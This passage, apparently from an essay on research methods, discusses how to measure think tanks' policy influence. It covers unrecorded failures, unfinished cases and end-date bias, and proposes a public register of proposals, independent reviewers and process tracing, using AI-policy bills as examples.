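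Quiet failures like this one are hard to find. Twelve of the 98 issues received no newspaper coverage, and even these had a lobbyist who could tell the researchers about them. An idea that a congressional aide dismissed in a single meeting probably left no public record.

Missing failures can reverse a conclusion. If, in the example of the 40 invented proposals, groups without contacts had made 60 more that failed and went unrecorded, their true adoption rate would be 1 in 70, or 1.4 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for groups with contacts. Contacts would then matter a great deal, although they looked useless in the original table.

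Counting unfinished cases as failures causes a different error, because it treats the lowest possible adoption rate as final. If ten of the 36 failures are bills still before a legislature, the rate could be anywhere from 10 per cent, if none of them passes, to 35 per cent, if all do. Licensing, for example, seemed to have failed in 2025 but was back in a Senate bill by December 2026.

Geddes gives an example of how the choice of end date can mislead. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that Chile would bring inflation under control as competing groups learned that their struggle over incomes was futile. Inflation was 33 per cent in 1959, 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, when his data ended. Later figures gave no evidence of such learning, and hyperinflation followed in the 1970s. A few more years of data would probably have changed his conclusion.

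The same caution applies to successes, since a later government can repeal a law. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have returned to the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, partly to see whether the original wins have lasted.

### A register, outside judges and process tracing

The simplest remedy is to record proposals before anyone knows their outcome. A university or a group of funders could keep a public register listing each proposal's date, text, supporters and target institution. Each entry would also set a date for checking the outcome and define adoption in advance, so that supporters could not later redefine success as having started a conversation. The entry for the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill might define adoption as a federal law requiring permits for advanced AI and set the check for January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

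American lobbying disclosures already record some failed attempts to influence policy, because organisations have to report which issues they lobby on, whatever the outcome. Baumgartner and his co-authors used these reports to draw their sample. But the reports leave out most research papers and informal advice, which think tanks often use to try to influence policy.

Think tanks might object that some of their work with officials is confidential. They could submit sealed entries for the register to publish after two years, though officials might still be reluctant to cooperate. Think tanks could also pad their records with proposals that were certain to pass. Asking outsiders to estimate each proposal's chances when it is submitted could discourage this, because easy successes would then count for less.

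People with no connection to the proposal should then decide what happened to it. Baumgartner's team recorded whether each side had achieved all, some or none of its goals at the end of the Congress in which they did the interviews, and again two years later. For AI proposals, two reviewers could separately compare the original text with the final law and publish any disagreements. Some disagreements would be reasonable, such as whether California's disclosure rule on outside evaluators diluted the original proposal or replaced it.

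Researchers could use a register and independent judges to establish how often proposals succeed, but not why a particular one succeeded. To explain a single case, they use process tracing, in which they reconstruct the steps that led to a decision and look for evidence that would distinguish one explanation from another. They must also state a counterfactual, a specific claim about what would have happened without the think tank.

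Congressional offices accepted three edits from the Center for AI Policy. Crediting the centre with the one about the safety office assumes that the bill would otherwise have given the office less power. A researcher could test this by comparing dated drafts, reading the emails and asking the congressional aides who else had suggested the change. The centre's claim would be much weaker if another group had proposed the same wording a week earlier, and much stronger if the aides had planned to leave the clause alone until the centre wrote to them.

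Tracing proposals takes a lot of work, so researchers could trace only some of those in a register. They should choose at random from the whole register, including failures, because a think tank asked to nominate its own cases would probably pick the ones that make it look influential.
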